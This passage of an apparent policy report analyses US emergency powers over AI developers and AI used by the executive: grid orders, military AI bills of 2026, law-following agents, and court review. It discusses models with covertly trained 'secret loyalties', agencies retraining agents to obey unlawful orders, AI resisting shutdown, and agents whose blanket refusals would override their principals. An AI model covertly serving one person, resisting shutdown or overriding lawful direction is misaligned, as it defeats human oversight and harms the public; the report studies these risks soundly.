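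The data center's owner, the developer, the utility or the state could challenge an electricity order if it harmed them. They must first ask the Energy Department for a rehearing, and the request counts as denied if the department doesn't answer within 30 days. They can then go to a federal appeals court. An order under section 215A could expire before that deadline. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018) let a company ask for reconsideration or an early end to the order, but the energy secretary decides both requests.

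The Campbell case shows how slow this process is. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) responded to objections to the department's August 2025 order in January 2026, after that order had expired. The Michigan Attorney General filed another rehearing request, more than 90 pages long, against the fifth order in the series. The appeals court eventually ruled on an order that was no longer in force. A ruling that late would help data centers facing future orders more than one that had already lost its customers.

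Section 706 has no special procedure for challenging an order, so a facility's owner would have to sue in an ordinary federal court. The statute provides compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, but it has no provision for paying the owner when the president closes one.

### What Congress could change

Two bills described by the Congressional Research Service would narrow section 202(c). S. 4337, the No Big Fossil Bailouts on Your Power Bill Act, would allow orders delaying a plant's retirement only when a grid operator asked for one and nothing else could meet the emergency. The Energy Bills Relief Act (H.R. 7977) would limit the power to emergencies that exist now or will occur within six months. It would also make every order expire after 90 days, including orders that do not affect environmental law, which would help a data center. Both bills mainly respond to the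 coal plants, and Congress would need to specify separately whether the secretary can disconnect a customer at all.

A ban on orders aimed at one company would address the fear that a president might use the grid to punish an AI developer. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had used a supply-chain designation to punish one. But the ban would also stop the government from disconnecting a single data center that was the source of an attack. Congress could instead require a technical reason for choosing a facility, such as its location, its power use or evidence of an attack. In a power shortage, the same rule would then apply to every large user in the area, regardless of what its owner had said about the administration.

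Limits on renewal would have made the biggest difference at Campbell, where Wright issued seven orders in 18 months. Section 215A requires the president to sign a new finding every 15 days, but the president can keep signing them. Congress could require approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the interstate grid, for any renewal after the first. The commission's staff could check the government's claims against the grid operators' data.

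Congress could also extend section 215A's notice requirement to sections 202(c) and 706. Giving notice takes little effort and delays nothing, but it is a weak limit on its own. The Campbell orders continued even though everyone in Congress could read about them.

An attack on the grid could cause blackouts within minutes, before a commission or a court could examine anything, which is a good reason not to require approval before the first order. The need for speed is a much weaker reason to reject limits on the second or third order, since officials will have had weeks to collect evidence by then. Section 215A already works roughly this way. It allows an immediate order without a hearing and requires a new finding to extend it.

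A narrow definition could still cause delay if officials had to ask lawyers whether an unfamiliar attack qualified. Congress could reduce that risk by defining the emergency by its effect on the grid, which operators can measure, rather than by the attacker's method or motive. Utilities and grid operators can also disconnect equipment to prevent a wider failure without waiting for the federal government, and in the first few minutes of an attack they would probably do so before the president had signed an order.

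## AI systems under the president's own command

A president needs a statute to command a private AI developer, but he already directs the AI systems that the executive branch uses, including models for military, intelligence and office work. Some researchers argue that replacing soldiers, analysts and clerks with AI would remove an old limit on presidential power, because people sometimes refuse unlawful orders and software might not.

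### The argument from lost refusal

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Applied to an American president, it has four steps:

1. A president cannot carry out a large unlawful plan alone, because he needs many people to do the work.
2. Some of those people will refuse, stall or tell someone, and a president who expects this may never give the order.
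3. AI systems can do more and more of the work, and they may obey whoever controls them unless someone builds them to refuse.
4. A president who replaced enough of those people with obedient AI could therefore carry out plans that his staff would once have stopped.

Two historical cases support the first two steps. The Soviet officials who tried to take power in August 1991 failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor. The refusals turned the firing into a scandal, and within two weeks Nixon's administration had to appoint a new prosecutor.

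Some laws depend on human staff in the same way. Federal tax law makes it a crime for the president to ask an employee of the Internal Revenue Service to audit a particular taxpayer, and the employee must report the request to an inspector general. If the agency used an AI agent to choose whom to audit, and the president's staff could give it instructions, no employee would receive the request, so nobody would have a duty to report it. Giving the instruction might not break the law either, because the law covers requests to an officer or employee.

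Rozenshtein's *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) argues that AI could give presidents more of the control that the unitary executive theory says they have. According to that theory, the Constitution puts the whole executive branch under the president's control, but in practice no president can supervise about two million civilian employees. AI could check their work against the president's wishes, and eventually do much of it. This would make it harder for officials to obstruct lawful policies that voters chose, as they sometimes do, but it would also make unlawful orders easier to carry out.

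The third step is the least certain because developers already train their models to refuse some requests, but much depends on which models the government buys. In January, Hegseth said the Pentagon wanted models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications," according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. A model could meet that standard and still refuse unlawful orders, but the standard does not require it to. An agency with its own copy of the model's weights could also retrain it to comply.

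Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments adopt rules against AI systems helping with a coup. They want audits to look for secret loyalties, where someone has trained a model to covertly serve one person. They also want several parts of government to have access to the most capable AI, so that no single office has abilities the others cannot match.

### How much the argument proves

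AI cannot yet do much of what a coup or a mass arrest requires. People still have to guard buildings, search houses and hold prisoners, and they can refuse. But many smaller abuses, such as picking political opponents to audit or compiling a list of protesters from phone records, are mostly desk work. Human refusal will therefore probably weaken as a check on surveillance and administration first, and on the use of force later.

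After Watergate, Congress placed inspectors general in federal agencies to investigate misconduct, and it could also write similar protections for the government's use of AI agents. But those earlier reforms came only after the abuse, and a president can weaken them, as Trump did by dismissing about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

AI might make a president easier to oversee. An agency can record every instruction given to an AI agent, while an official's spoken order can leave no trace. Investigators could use another AI system to search millions of decisions for a pattern, such as audits that fall mostly on one party's donors. The records help only if someone outside the president's control can read them. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, would be a sensible choice.

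A president already commands soldiers and police, while a company would first have to gain control of them. Some critics still worry more about private companies than about presidents, because a few developers train the models that agencies, banks and the public use, and nobody elects their executives. Davidson and colleagues share part of this concern and include company leaders among the people who might use AI to seize power.

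The danger from companies is still a good reason not to make AI developers the main check on government. Anthropic's two contract restrictions provided some of the restraint that a reluctant official might once have provided. But the Pentagon could look for another supplier, and a company that decides which lawful orders to accept gains some public power. Congress could set rules for both the government and developers.

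### What the law already limits

#### Weapons and nuclear launch

The Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It allows weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, but such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review some of these weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase about human judgment has lacked a clear definition.

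The directive is department policy, so the defense secretary or the president can rewrite it without Congress. The rule on nuclear weapons is firmer because it is in a statute, which a president cannot repeal. In the defense authorization law for fiscal 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. However, the provision only states policy and sets no penalty.

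#### Surveillance

Surveillance law comes from the Constitution, statutes and presidential orders. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order before the government wiretaps someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records agencies can keep on how Americans use their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorized law enforcement. A president cannot change the Constitution or these statutes alone, but he can change Executive Order 12333, which governs much of the other intelligence collection, and the Pentagon can revise its own rules on information about Americans.

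Most of these limits concern how the government collects information and do much less to restrict how it analyzes data it already has or can buy. Data brokers sell location records from phone apps, and no general federal law stops an agency from buying them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a phone company's location records covering an extended period, but it did not decide whether the rule covers purchased data. An AI system could use such records to follow everyone in them, not just the few hundred people a team of analysts might follow.

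#### Soldiers as police

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. If the Army ran an AI system that picked out protesters for arrest, this would probably count as using part of the Army, even if no soldier went near the protest.

The Posse Comitatus Act does not cover the FBI, the immigration police or a National Guard unit under a governor's command. Other statutes let the military share information with civilian police and lend them equipment. A president could therefore avoid the Act by having a civilian agency run the same AI system. Criminal enforcement is unlikely while the president directs the prosecutors, although states can sue. In September 2025 a federal judge in California held that troops Trump had sent to Los Angeles violated the Act, and the government appealed.

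The largest exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of statutes that originated in the country's first decades. It lets the president use troops to suppress an insurrection when a state asks for help. He can also act without a request when rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it "impracticable" to enforce federal law through the courts, or when violence deprives people of their constitutional rights and the state does not protect them. President Dwight Eisenhower used it in 1957 to protect Black students in Little Rock, Arkansas, against the governor's wishes.

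The president must first order the people involved to disperse. He does not need to declare a national emergency or get approval from Congress, and the Act sets no time limit. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a case about an earlier militia law, the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether the emergency exists.

If a president invoked the Insurrection Act, soldiers could use AI to police a city, but the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes would still apply. If Congress separately banned some military uses of AI on Americans, that ban would probably still apply too, unless Congress wrote an exception.

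### The 2026 bills

Four Democratic senators introduced separate bills to turn some of these policies into law. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wrote the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and Kirsten Gillibrand of New York wrote the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Mark Kelly of Arizona followed with the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and Adam Schiff of California with the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Slotkin and Kelly had appeared in a 2025 video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders.

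The Senate referred all four bills to its Armed Services Committee, which wrote its own limits into S. 4784, its version of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee mostly followed a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, also Democrats, and borrowed heavily from Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted the text.

| Bill | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear weapons | Surveillance of people in the United States |
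|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, S. 4113 | No lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | No AI for "the execution of launching or detonating" one | No monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting "without an individualized, articulable legal basis" |
| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | Bans most weapons that select and attack targets on their own | No AI to select targets, launch or detonate | Bans six kinds of analysis of Americans, including tracking and risk scores |
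| Kelly, S. 4682 | Weapons must allow "ultimate human responsibility" | No provision | No provision |
| Schiff, S. 4697 | A commander must have "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | No "removing a human from the chain of decisionmaking" | No location tracking without a court order or other legal requirement |
| Senate committee, S. 4784 | No lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" | No AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" | No monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting, in less specific terms than other bills |

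All five texts concern the Defense Department, so they would not stop the IRS, the FBI or the immigration police from using AI in ways the texts forbid to the military.

#### Who can refuse a nuclear order

American law leaves the decision to launch a nuclear weapon to the president, and *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, defends keeping it "solely with the Commander in Chief." But officers receive and carry out the launch order, and they are the people who might refuse an unlawful one.

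Slotkin's bill protects the officers' role by barring AI from executing a launch. Schiff's bill does so more explicitly, by keeping humans in the chain that carries out the president's decisions. The committee's wording covers the decision to initiate a launch and, read narrowly, would let the Pentagon automate the officers' work after the president had decided. Only Gillibrand's bill expressly stops AI from selecting nuclear targets.

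#### Weapons that choose their targets

The defense secretary could personally waive Slotkin's limit on autonomous weapons for a particular weapon for up to a year, and renew the waiver for up to a year. To do this, the secretary would have to certify to Congress that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the weapon is no more likely than trained human operators to do something its commander did not intend. The second condition is a useful safety test, but it does not address unlawful orders, because a weapon that carries out a criminal order may be doing exactly what its commander intended.

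Gillibrand's bill would not give the secretary such a waiver. It would exempt from its ban weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, as well as supervised systems that defend bases, ships or aircraft with people aboard. To field any other autonomous weapon, the Pentagon would need Congress to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. Under the bill's fast-track procedure, a committee would have 20 days to act and the Senate could debate for at most ten hours. Approval would last three years. If Congress did not act, the ban would stay in force, whereas inaction allows a declared national emergency to continue.

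Kelly's bill is more flexible. Its design rules apply "to the maximum extent practicable," and several apply only "when appropriate given system design." The Pentagon's testing director would have to certify weapons that can attack without human supervision before troops used them. Supervised systems that intercept incoming threats would be exempt. The testing director works for the defense secretary, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

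Schiff's bill would make the highest-ranking officer in command of a weapon accountable for each attack, however much AI contributed. Three senior officials would have to jointly approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon developed or fielded it, except for some defensive systems. The bill would also bar a drone that lost contact with its operator from picking new targets. An enemy could exploit this rule by jamming the signal, so the Pentagon would object that the drone might fail just when troops needed it. Without the rule, nobody could stop a drone that had lost contact from attacking the wrong people.

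These texts differ in how well they protect a person's ability to refuse an order. If a person must select each target, a crew member can refuse to select one. If the law requires only "appropriate" judgment, the Pentagon might argue that one commander's decision to launch a hundred drones is enough, in which case a president would need the cooperation of one officer instead of a hundred.

Even a law that closely follows the 2023 directive would have some effect, because a president could no longer change the policy alone. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kelly's provision turns the directive into law. The committee's version would also require records of failures, near misses, and how weapons selected their targets.

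Vice President JD Vance, a Republican, has also raised the concern, telling Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers in war, NOTUS reported. The Pentagon maintains that it already acts as Slotkin's bill would require. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in a statement carried by Newswav that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the bill would require little change at the Pentagon, and it would also bind later administrations.

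#### Using AI to watch Americans

If the Army bought phone location data to identify everyone who attended a protest outside a base in Texas, Slotkin's bill would require it to have a legal reason specific to each person. Attendance alone would not be enough, because the bill forbids AI monitoring aimed solely at activity the First Amendment protects. Buying the data would not avoid the rule, which applies "regardless of the origin of the data used." The secretary could not suspend this limit, because the bill's waiver covers only weapons.

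Gillibrand's bill would also bar the Army from using AI to identify the protesters or map their contacts, with exceptions for cybersecurity, consent and a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the military. Under the last exception, a credible plan to attack the base would justify looking for the attackers. But an officer might treat the whole crowd as part of the threat, and the bill does not require a judge to approve the search. Schiff's bill would usually require a court order to track the protesters' locations, and it would stop the Pentagon from buying their personal data.

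The committee's bill, which had the best chance of becoming law, would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). But the Arms Control Association found the bill's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. That is a serious weakness if AI is likely to replace analysts before it replaces soldiers.

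#### Status of the defense bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the Senate committee approved its own version a week later, 18 to 9, and that the House text required updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. Senator Gillibrand, whose bill to regulate military uses of AI had no cosponsors, planned to offer parts of it as amendments, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

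Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) that would restrict AI systems that could resist shutdown or could release a nuclear weapon on their own.

On July 14 a motion to begin considering S. 4784 received 50 Senate votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House passed its bill on July 22. Negotiators then combined it with the Senate committee's version, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on December 8. Both chambers still had to pass that text and send it to the president. Negotiators can rewrite or drop provisions, so the committee's June wording on AI has no legal force unless the final law includes it.

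### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

The bills mostly try to keep a person in the decision. *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter (2025), argues for another approach, in which AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government would obey the people they work for only within the law and would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Programmers would not have to translate every statute into code, because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal text.

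This would work well for an order that is plainly illegal. An agent that chooses taxpayers for audit could refuse to target the president's critics and report the attempt. Career threats that might wear down a human official would not affect it. Orders whose legality is disputed are much harder to handle.

Suppose protesters block the entrance to an immigration office in Chicago. The president invokes the Insurrection Act and tells an Army AI agent to use purchased phone data to list everyone at the protest, and to send soldiers the organizers' addresses so the soldiers can detain them. The Justice Department approves the order. The governor of Illinois calls it illegal and sues, but no court has ruled.

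If the agent follows the Justice Department's opinion, the president effectively decides, because he appoints the department's leaders and can replace them. If the agent relies on its own reading of the law, its training may determine its answer, which gives the developer a great deal of influence. Every copy of the agent would also tend to make the same mistake, whereas a thousand officials might disagree. Waiting for a court would avoid these problems, but in a real insurrection people could die before a judge ruled.

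The agent could instead treat the parts of the order separately. Under *Martin v. Mott*, the decision to invoke the Insurrection Act belongs largely to the president, so the agent should not overrule it. It should refuse to list people merely for attending a protest, because the First Amendment protects peaceful assembly. Detaining organizers who blocked the entrance might be lawful, so the agent could explain the legal doubt and leave that decision to a named officer, who would have to sign for it and could refuse. The agent could also send a record to a court or a congressional investigator.

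Military law treats human soldiers in a roughly similar way. It presumes that orders are lawful, and a soldier who disobeys one risks punishment if a court finds that it was lawful. But no soldier may obey a patently illegal order, such as one to murder a prisoner. An AI agent that refused every doubtful order would have more power over the president than any soldier has.

Congress would need a way to check that the agents refuse unlawful orders, because an agency could retrain an agent or replace it with one that always obeys. The Government Accountability Office could test agents before agencies use them for policing, surveillance or force, and again after each update. The tests should also include lawful orders, since an agent that refused those could endanger soldiers. A president might object that Congress cannot impose such conditions on the commander in chief. The same objection applies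 to the bills' limits on military AI.

Human officials sometimes resist orders that are lawful but cruel or reckless, while an AI agent that only follows the law would carry them out. Congress could therefore reserve a few tasks for people, such as approving detentions and the use of force against Americans.

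## What courts will and will not stop

A company or customer that thinks an emergency order is unlawful can ask a federal judge to block it. The judge may have to decide whether the emergency or threat is real and whether the statute allows the government's response. Judges usually accept the president's view that an emergency exists, but they decide for themselves what the statute allows.

Suppose a president declares an emergency over foreign hackers who use AI, then relies on IEEPA to confiscate an American AI developer. A judge would block the confiscation because IEEPA does not permit it, but would probably not consider whether the hackers are dangerous enough to justify an emergency.

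In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Congress can still explicitly give an official discretion. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president decide what national defense requires.

### Whether the emergency is real

How closely a judge examines an emergency depends largely on how Congress wrote the statute. The National Emergencies Act does not define "emergency," so a judge has little to compare a declaration with. The Federal Power Act lists conditions for an electricity emergency, which allowed the D.C. Circuit to rule that the planned closure of the Campbell coal plant was not one. The law on foreign investment, by contrast, bars courts from reviewing the president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security (Del Terzo, 2026, *Article I and the Major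 Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*).

Judges can also reject a reason that they think is false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the evidence did not match the commerce secretary's explanation for it. Judge Lin likewise found no credible threat behind the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The D.C. Circuit, however, accepted the Pentagon's reasons under the other statute.

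The case for deference is that judges lack the information and the speed to second-guess a president in a crisis. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign government is about to misuse a model but be unable to explain how they know without exposing a source. A judge who wrongly blocks an order could allow an attack that nobody can undo. Justice Department lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque," according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

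The argument for judicial deference is strongest for predictions, such as what a hostile government will do next. It is weaker for claims that experts can check, such as whether other models could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. Officials, like judges, cannot see inside an opaque model, so a judge can reasonably ask what tests they ran. Judges can also read classified evidence in private. Having better information about a threat does not make a president better at determining what Congress meant by a statute.

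### The tariff case

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) is the most important recent ruling on emergency powers. In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and over the country's trade deficits. He then used IEEPA to impose tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods, 10 percent on most Chinese goods, and later at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates repeatedly, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Several small businesses and 12 states sued.

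The government conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so its case depended on the words in IEEPA that let him "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that those words do not authorize tariffs. It did not decide whether the drugs or the trade deficits were a genuine emergency.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned in the main opinion that a tariff is a tax, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. IEEPA lists nine things a president can do, such as investigate, block or prohibit a transaction, and none of them raises revenue. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.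 And no previous president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the statute's almost 50 years.

#### The majority's split over major questions

The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorize the most significant powers. Roberts relied on it, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Roberts rejected the government's request for exceptions for emergency statutes and foreign affairs.

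Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of IEEPA was enough to decide the case. She paired the statute's nine verbs with the 11 kinds of transaction they apply to, counted 99 possible powers, and pointed out that none of the 98 powers not in dispute raises revenue. Jackson added that the congressional committees behind the law had described a power to control or freeze foreign property.

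Gorsuch sees the doctrine as protecting Congress's constitutional role, so in his view Congress must clearly state any extraordinary power it gives away. Barrett sees it as part of reading a statute in context and would accept less obvious signs that Congress meant to grant the power. An AI order based on vague statutory language but supported by long practice would therefore have a better chance with Barrett.

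#### The dissents

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports. President Nixon imposed them in 1971, and a court upheld them under an earlier statute with the same wording. In 1976 the Supreme Court let President Gerald Ford charge fees on imported oil under a law that allowed him to "adjust" imports. Kavanaugh also thought it made little sense to let a president block every import from China but not charge a $1 tariff on one. Roberts answered that a tariff is a different kind of power because it raises money, however little.

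Kavanaugh would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs, because Congress usually intends to give presidents flexibility there. Thomas argued in a separate dissent that Congress can freely delegate its power over foreign trade, since importing goods is a privilege rather than a right.

### What the ruling settles

The ruling establishes that declaring an emergency does not add to the powers Congress listed in IEEPA. Presidents can still use the statute to freeze property and prohibit transactions. Roberts expressly declined to define the full extent of the power to regulate imports.

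The Court did not decide whether judges can review a declaration of emergency. The government had argued that they cannot, and Roberts cited that argument as a reason to doubt that Congress had handed over so much power.

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) calls the Court's refusal to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine a holding, but only three justices joined it. Challengers have a better precedent in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the student debt case, in which a six-justice majority rejected nearly the same argument for an exemption.

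There is no such majority for foreign affairs. Kavanaugh counted at most three justices who would apply the doctrine there, because the three dissenters oppose doing so and Kagan's group does not use the doctrine. A president defending an AI order would therefore want to present it as foreign policy.

Gorsuch suggested asking whether the president has any constitutional power of his own over the subject. Del Terzo applies this test to export controls. A president restricting chips for weapons can point to his role as commander in chief, but he has little independent authority over civilian AI or cloud computing. Del Terzo concludes that an order covering those depends almost entirely on the wording of the statute.

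### Two orders to AI companies

#### Blocking foreign customers under IEEPA

Suppose hackers in three countries use an American AI model through a cloud service to attack hospitals. The president declares an emergency and orders the developer to stop serving customers in those countries.

The government would have a good case for cutting off foreign customers. IEEPA expressly lets the president prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign national has "any interest," and a customer's paid subscription arguably qualifies. Such an order would resemble the sanctions that presidents have imposed under IEEPA for decades. The tariff ruling also helps the government, because Roberts contrasted tariffs with this kind of restriction.

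The developer could answer that renting access to a model gives a customer no interest in any property. Its better argument would be IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which bars a president from regulating them even "indirectly." Courts relied on that exemption to block the first Trump administration's attempt to restrict TikTok, but Del Terzo notes that Congress later passed a law specifically about TikTok and the Supreme Court upheld it.

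The government would probably persuade a court that IEEPA allows it to cut off a service, but it could still lose because of the exemption. Its case would be harder if the order covered every foreign customer. The president may use IEEPA's powers only to "deal with" the declared threat, and a threat from hackers in three countries does not obviously justify cutting off a hospital in Norway. The federal trade court ruled against the drug-related tariffs on this ground in 2025, but the Supreme Court did not need to consider that argument.

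#### Licensing every frontier model under a general security clause

Suppose the president orders every developer of a frontier model to get a federal license before releasing it to anyone, including Americans. He relies on his power under Title I of the Defense Production Act to allocate services on conditions he deems "necessary or appropriate."

The tariff ruling gives the government an unexpected argument for broad power under Title I. Roberts distinguished Ford's oil fees partly because the statute behind them, the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, let the president take whatever action "he deems necessary," while IEEPA has no such language. Title I, like the 1962 act, has such language. The government could add that frontier models can help people carry out cyberattacks, so deciding who may use them is a matter of national defense.

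The developers would reply that Title I concerns who gets supplies the country needs, and that allocating a service is very different from deciding whether anyone may offer it. When Congress wants a licensing system, it creates one explicitly, as it did for nuclear reactors and broadcasters. No president has used Title I this way since 1950. The order would also affect a large domestic industry, which makes it resemble the COVID-19 vaccine mandate that the Supreme Court blocked in 2022. The government had based that mandate on a general power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions."

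The licensing order would probably fail. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would want clearer statutory language, and the other justices could reach the same result by reading "allocate" in context. But Gorsuch pointed out that Kagan and Sotomayor had read broad statutes generously in earlier cases, including the vaccine case. Kavanaugh might treat the order as a national security matter and decline to apply the major questions doctrine.

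### Why many orders never get a ruling

The tariffs were unusually easy to challenge because importers paid them directly and could prove what they had lost. Still, the Supreme Court did not rule until about a year after the first tariffs, even though it had expedited the case. By then the government had collected an estimated $170 billion, and the Court did not settle how to refund it. An AI company could lose most of its customers in that time.

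Many AI orders would be harder to challenge. An is-informed letter goes to one company and the government does not have to publish it, so customers may know only that a model is no longer available. The company itself often prefers to negotiate, because a lawsuit may bring more scrutiny from the agency that controls its licenses.

Export controls are also hard to challenge in court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. A company or customer can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute. But courts rarely accept the second argument, which the Supreme Court compared to a "Hail Mary pass" in 2025.

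#### Whether customers can sue

To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the order caused and that a court can remedy. Legion, the legal software company that sued over the June order, said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Losing a paid service is an injury, but the government could object that a court cannot remedy it, because a ruling for Legion would not oblige Anthropic to restore the model.

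That objection looks weak in a challenge to a formal order. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge rules on carmakers because it was predictable how carmakers would respond if the producers won. Anthropic's response would have been predictable too, since it wanted to sell Fable 5.

Customers are in a worse position when officials persuade a developer informally. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users could not sue over government pressure on the platforms, partly because the platforms might have removed the posts anyway. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, and a customer excluded from it would have faced the same difficulty.

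#### When the government withdraws the order

Courts usually dismiss a case as moot once there is nothing left to remedy. Legion dropped its suit after Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the controls. That same month, Judge Richard Leon denied a request to halt Trump's planned $1.8 billion "weaponization" fund. The Miami Herald reported that he did so because the Justice Department said it had abandoned the plan, even though Trump kept praising the idea. The department made the same argument to another judge, citing the acting attorney general's statements to Congress, according to JURIST's *Trump administration declares $1.7B ‘anti-weaponization fund’ defunct in court filing* (2026).

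The government cannot always end a case this way. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let a man continue his suit after the FBI took him off the No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on. Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the controls on Anthropic, so Legion would have had a reasonable argument for continuing its suit. But Legion had its model back, and more litigation would have cost money.

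#### Whom a ruling protects

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack authority to issue injunctions that protect everyone affected by a policy. An injunction should give the plaintiffs complete relief and no more. If Legion had won an injunction, its Canadian developers might have regained access to Fable 5 while other customers' foreign employees remained blocked. If Anthropic had sued and won, the injunction would have let it serve all its customers again.

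Customers can still try to sue together as a class. The Court also did not decide whether judges can cancel an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the exemption for export controls makes it doubtful that they could cancel an order like Lutnick's this way.

### What Congress could change

Congress could state how closely judges should examine the evidence for an order that withdraws an AI model. Under the familiar "substantial evidence" standard, a judge decides whether a reasonable person could reach the official's conclusion from the record. Under that standard, Lutnick would have had to show the judge Amazon's report in June and explain what Fable 5 gave attackers that other models did not. An order would probably pass if it was based on classified tests showing that a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, even if some experts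 disagreed. Under a stricter standard, judges would make the decision afresh and would have to choose between experts on difficult technical predictions.

Congress could remove the export control exemption for these orders and give customers an explicit right to sue. The Constitution would still require a concrete injury, so the right should go to people or businesses that lost a service they were using. Thousands might sue over a popular model, so Congress could send all the cases to one court and let it decide a few representative claims first. Congress should name the court clearly, because the two businesses in *Learning Resources* sued in the wrong one. The Supreme Court ordered their case dismissed and decided the issue in the companion case.

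A ruling needs to come quickly to be useful, and the Supreme Court can move fast when it has to. It heard the challenge to the TikTok law on January 10, 2025, and ruled a week later, two days before the law took effect. Congress could require courts to hear a challenge to an AI order within seven days and decide it within another seven. Under those deadlines, Anthropic would have had a ruling by June 26 if it had sued on the day it received Lutnick's letter. A rushed judge might make mistakes, so the order could stay in force until the decision, and the losing side could appeal.

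Congress could also make it harder for an agency to avoid a ruling by withdrawing its order. It cannot tell judges to decide a dispute that is over, but it could let plaintiffs claim a small fixed sum for an unlawful order. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that a claim for even one dollar can allow a case to continue after the challenged policy ends. The federal government is normally immune from such claims, so Congress would have to waive that immunity. With such a law, Legion could have continued its case after July 1. A ruling months later would not have recovered the business it lost, but it could have settled, before another commerce secretary sent a similar letter, whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

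## Making emergencies expire unless Congress approves them

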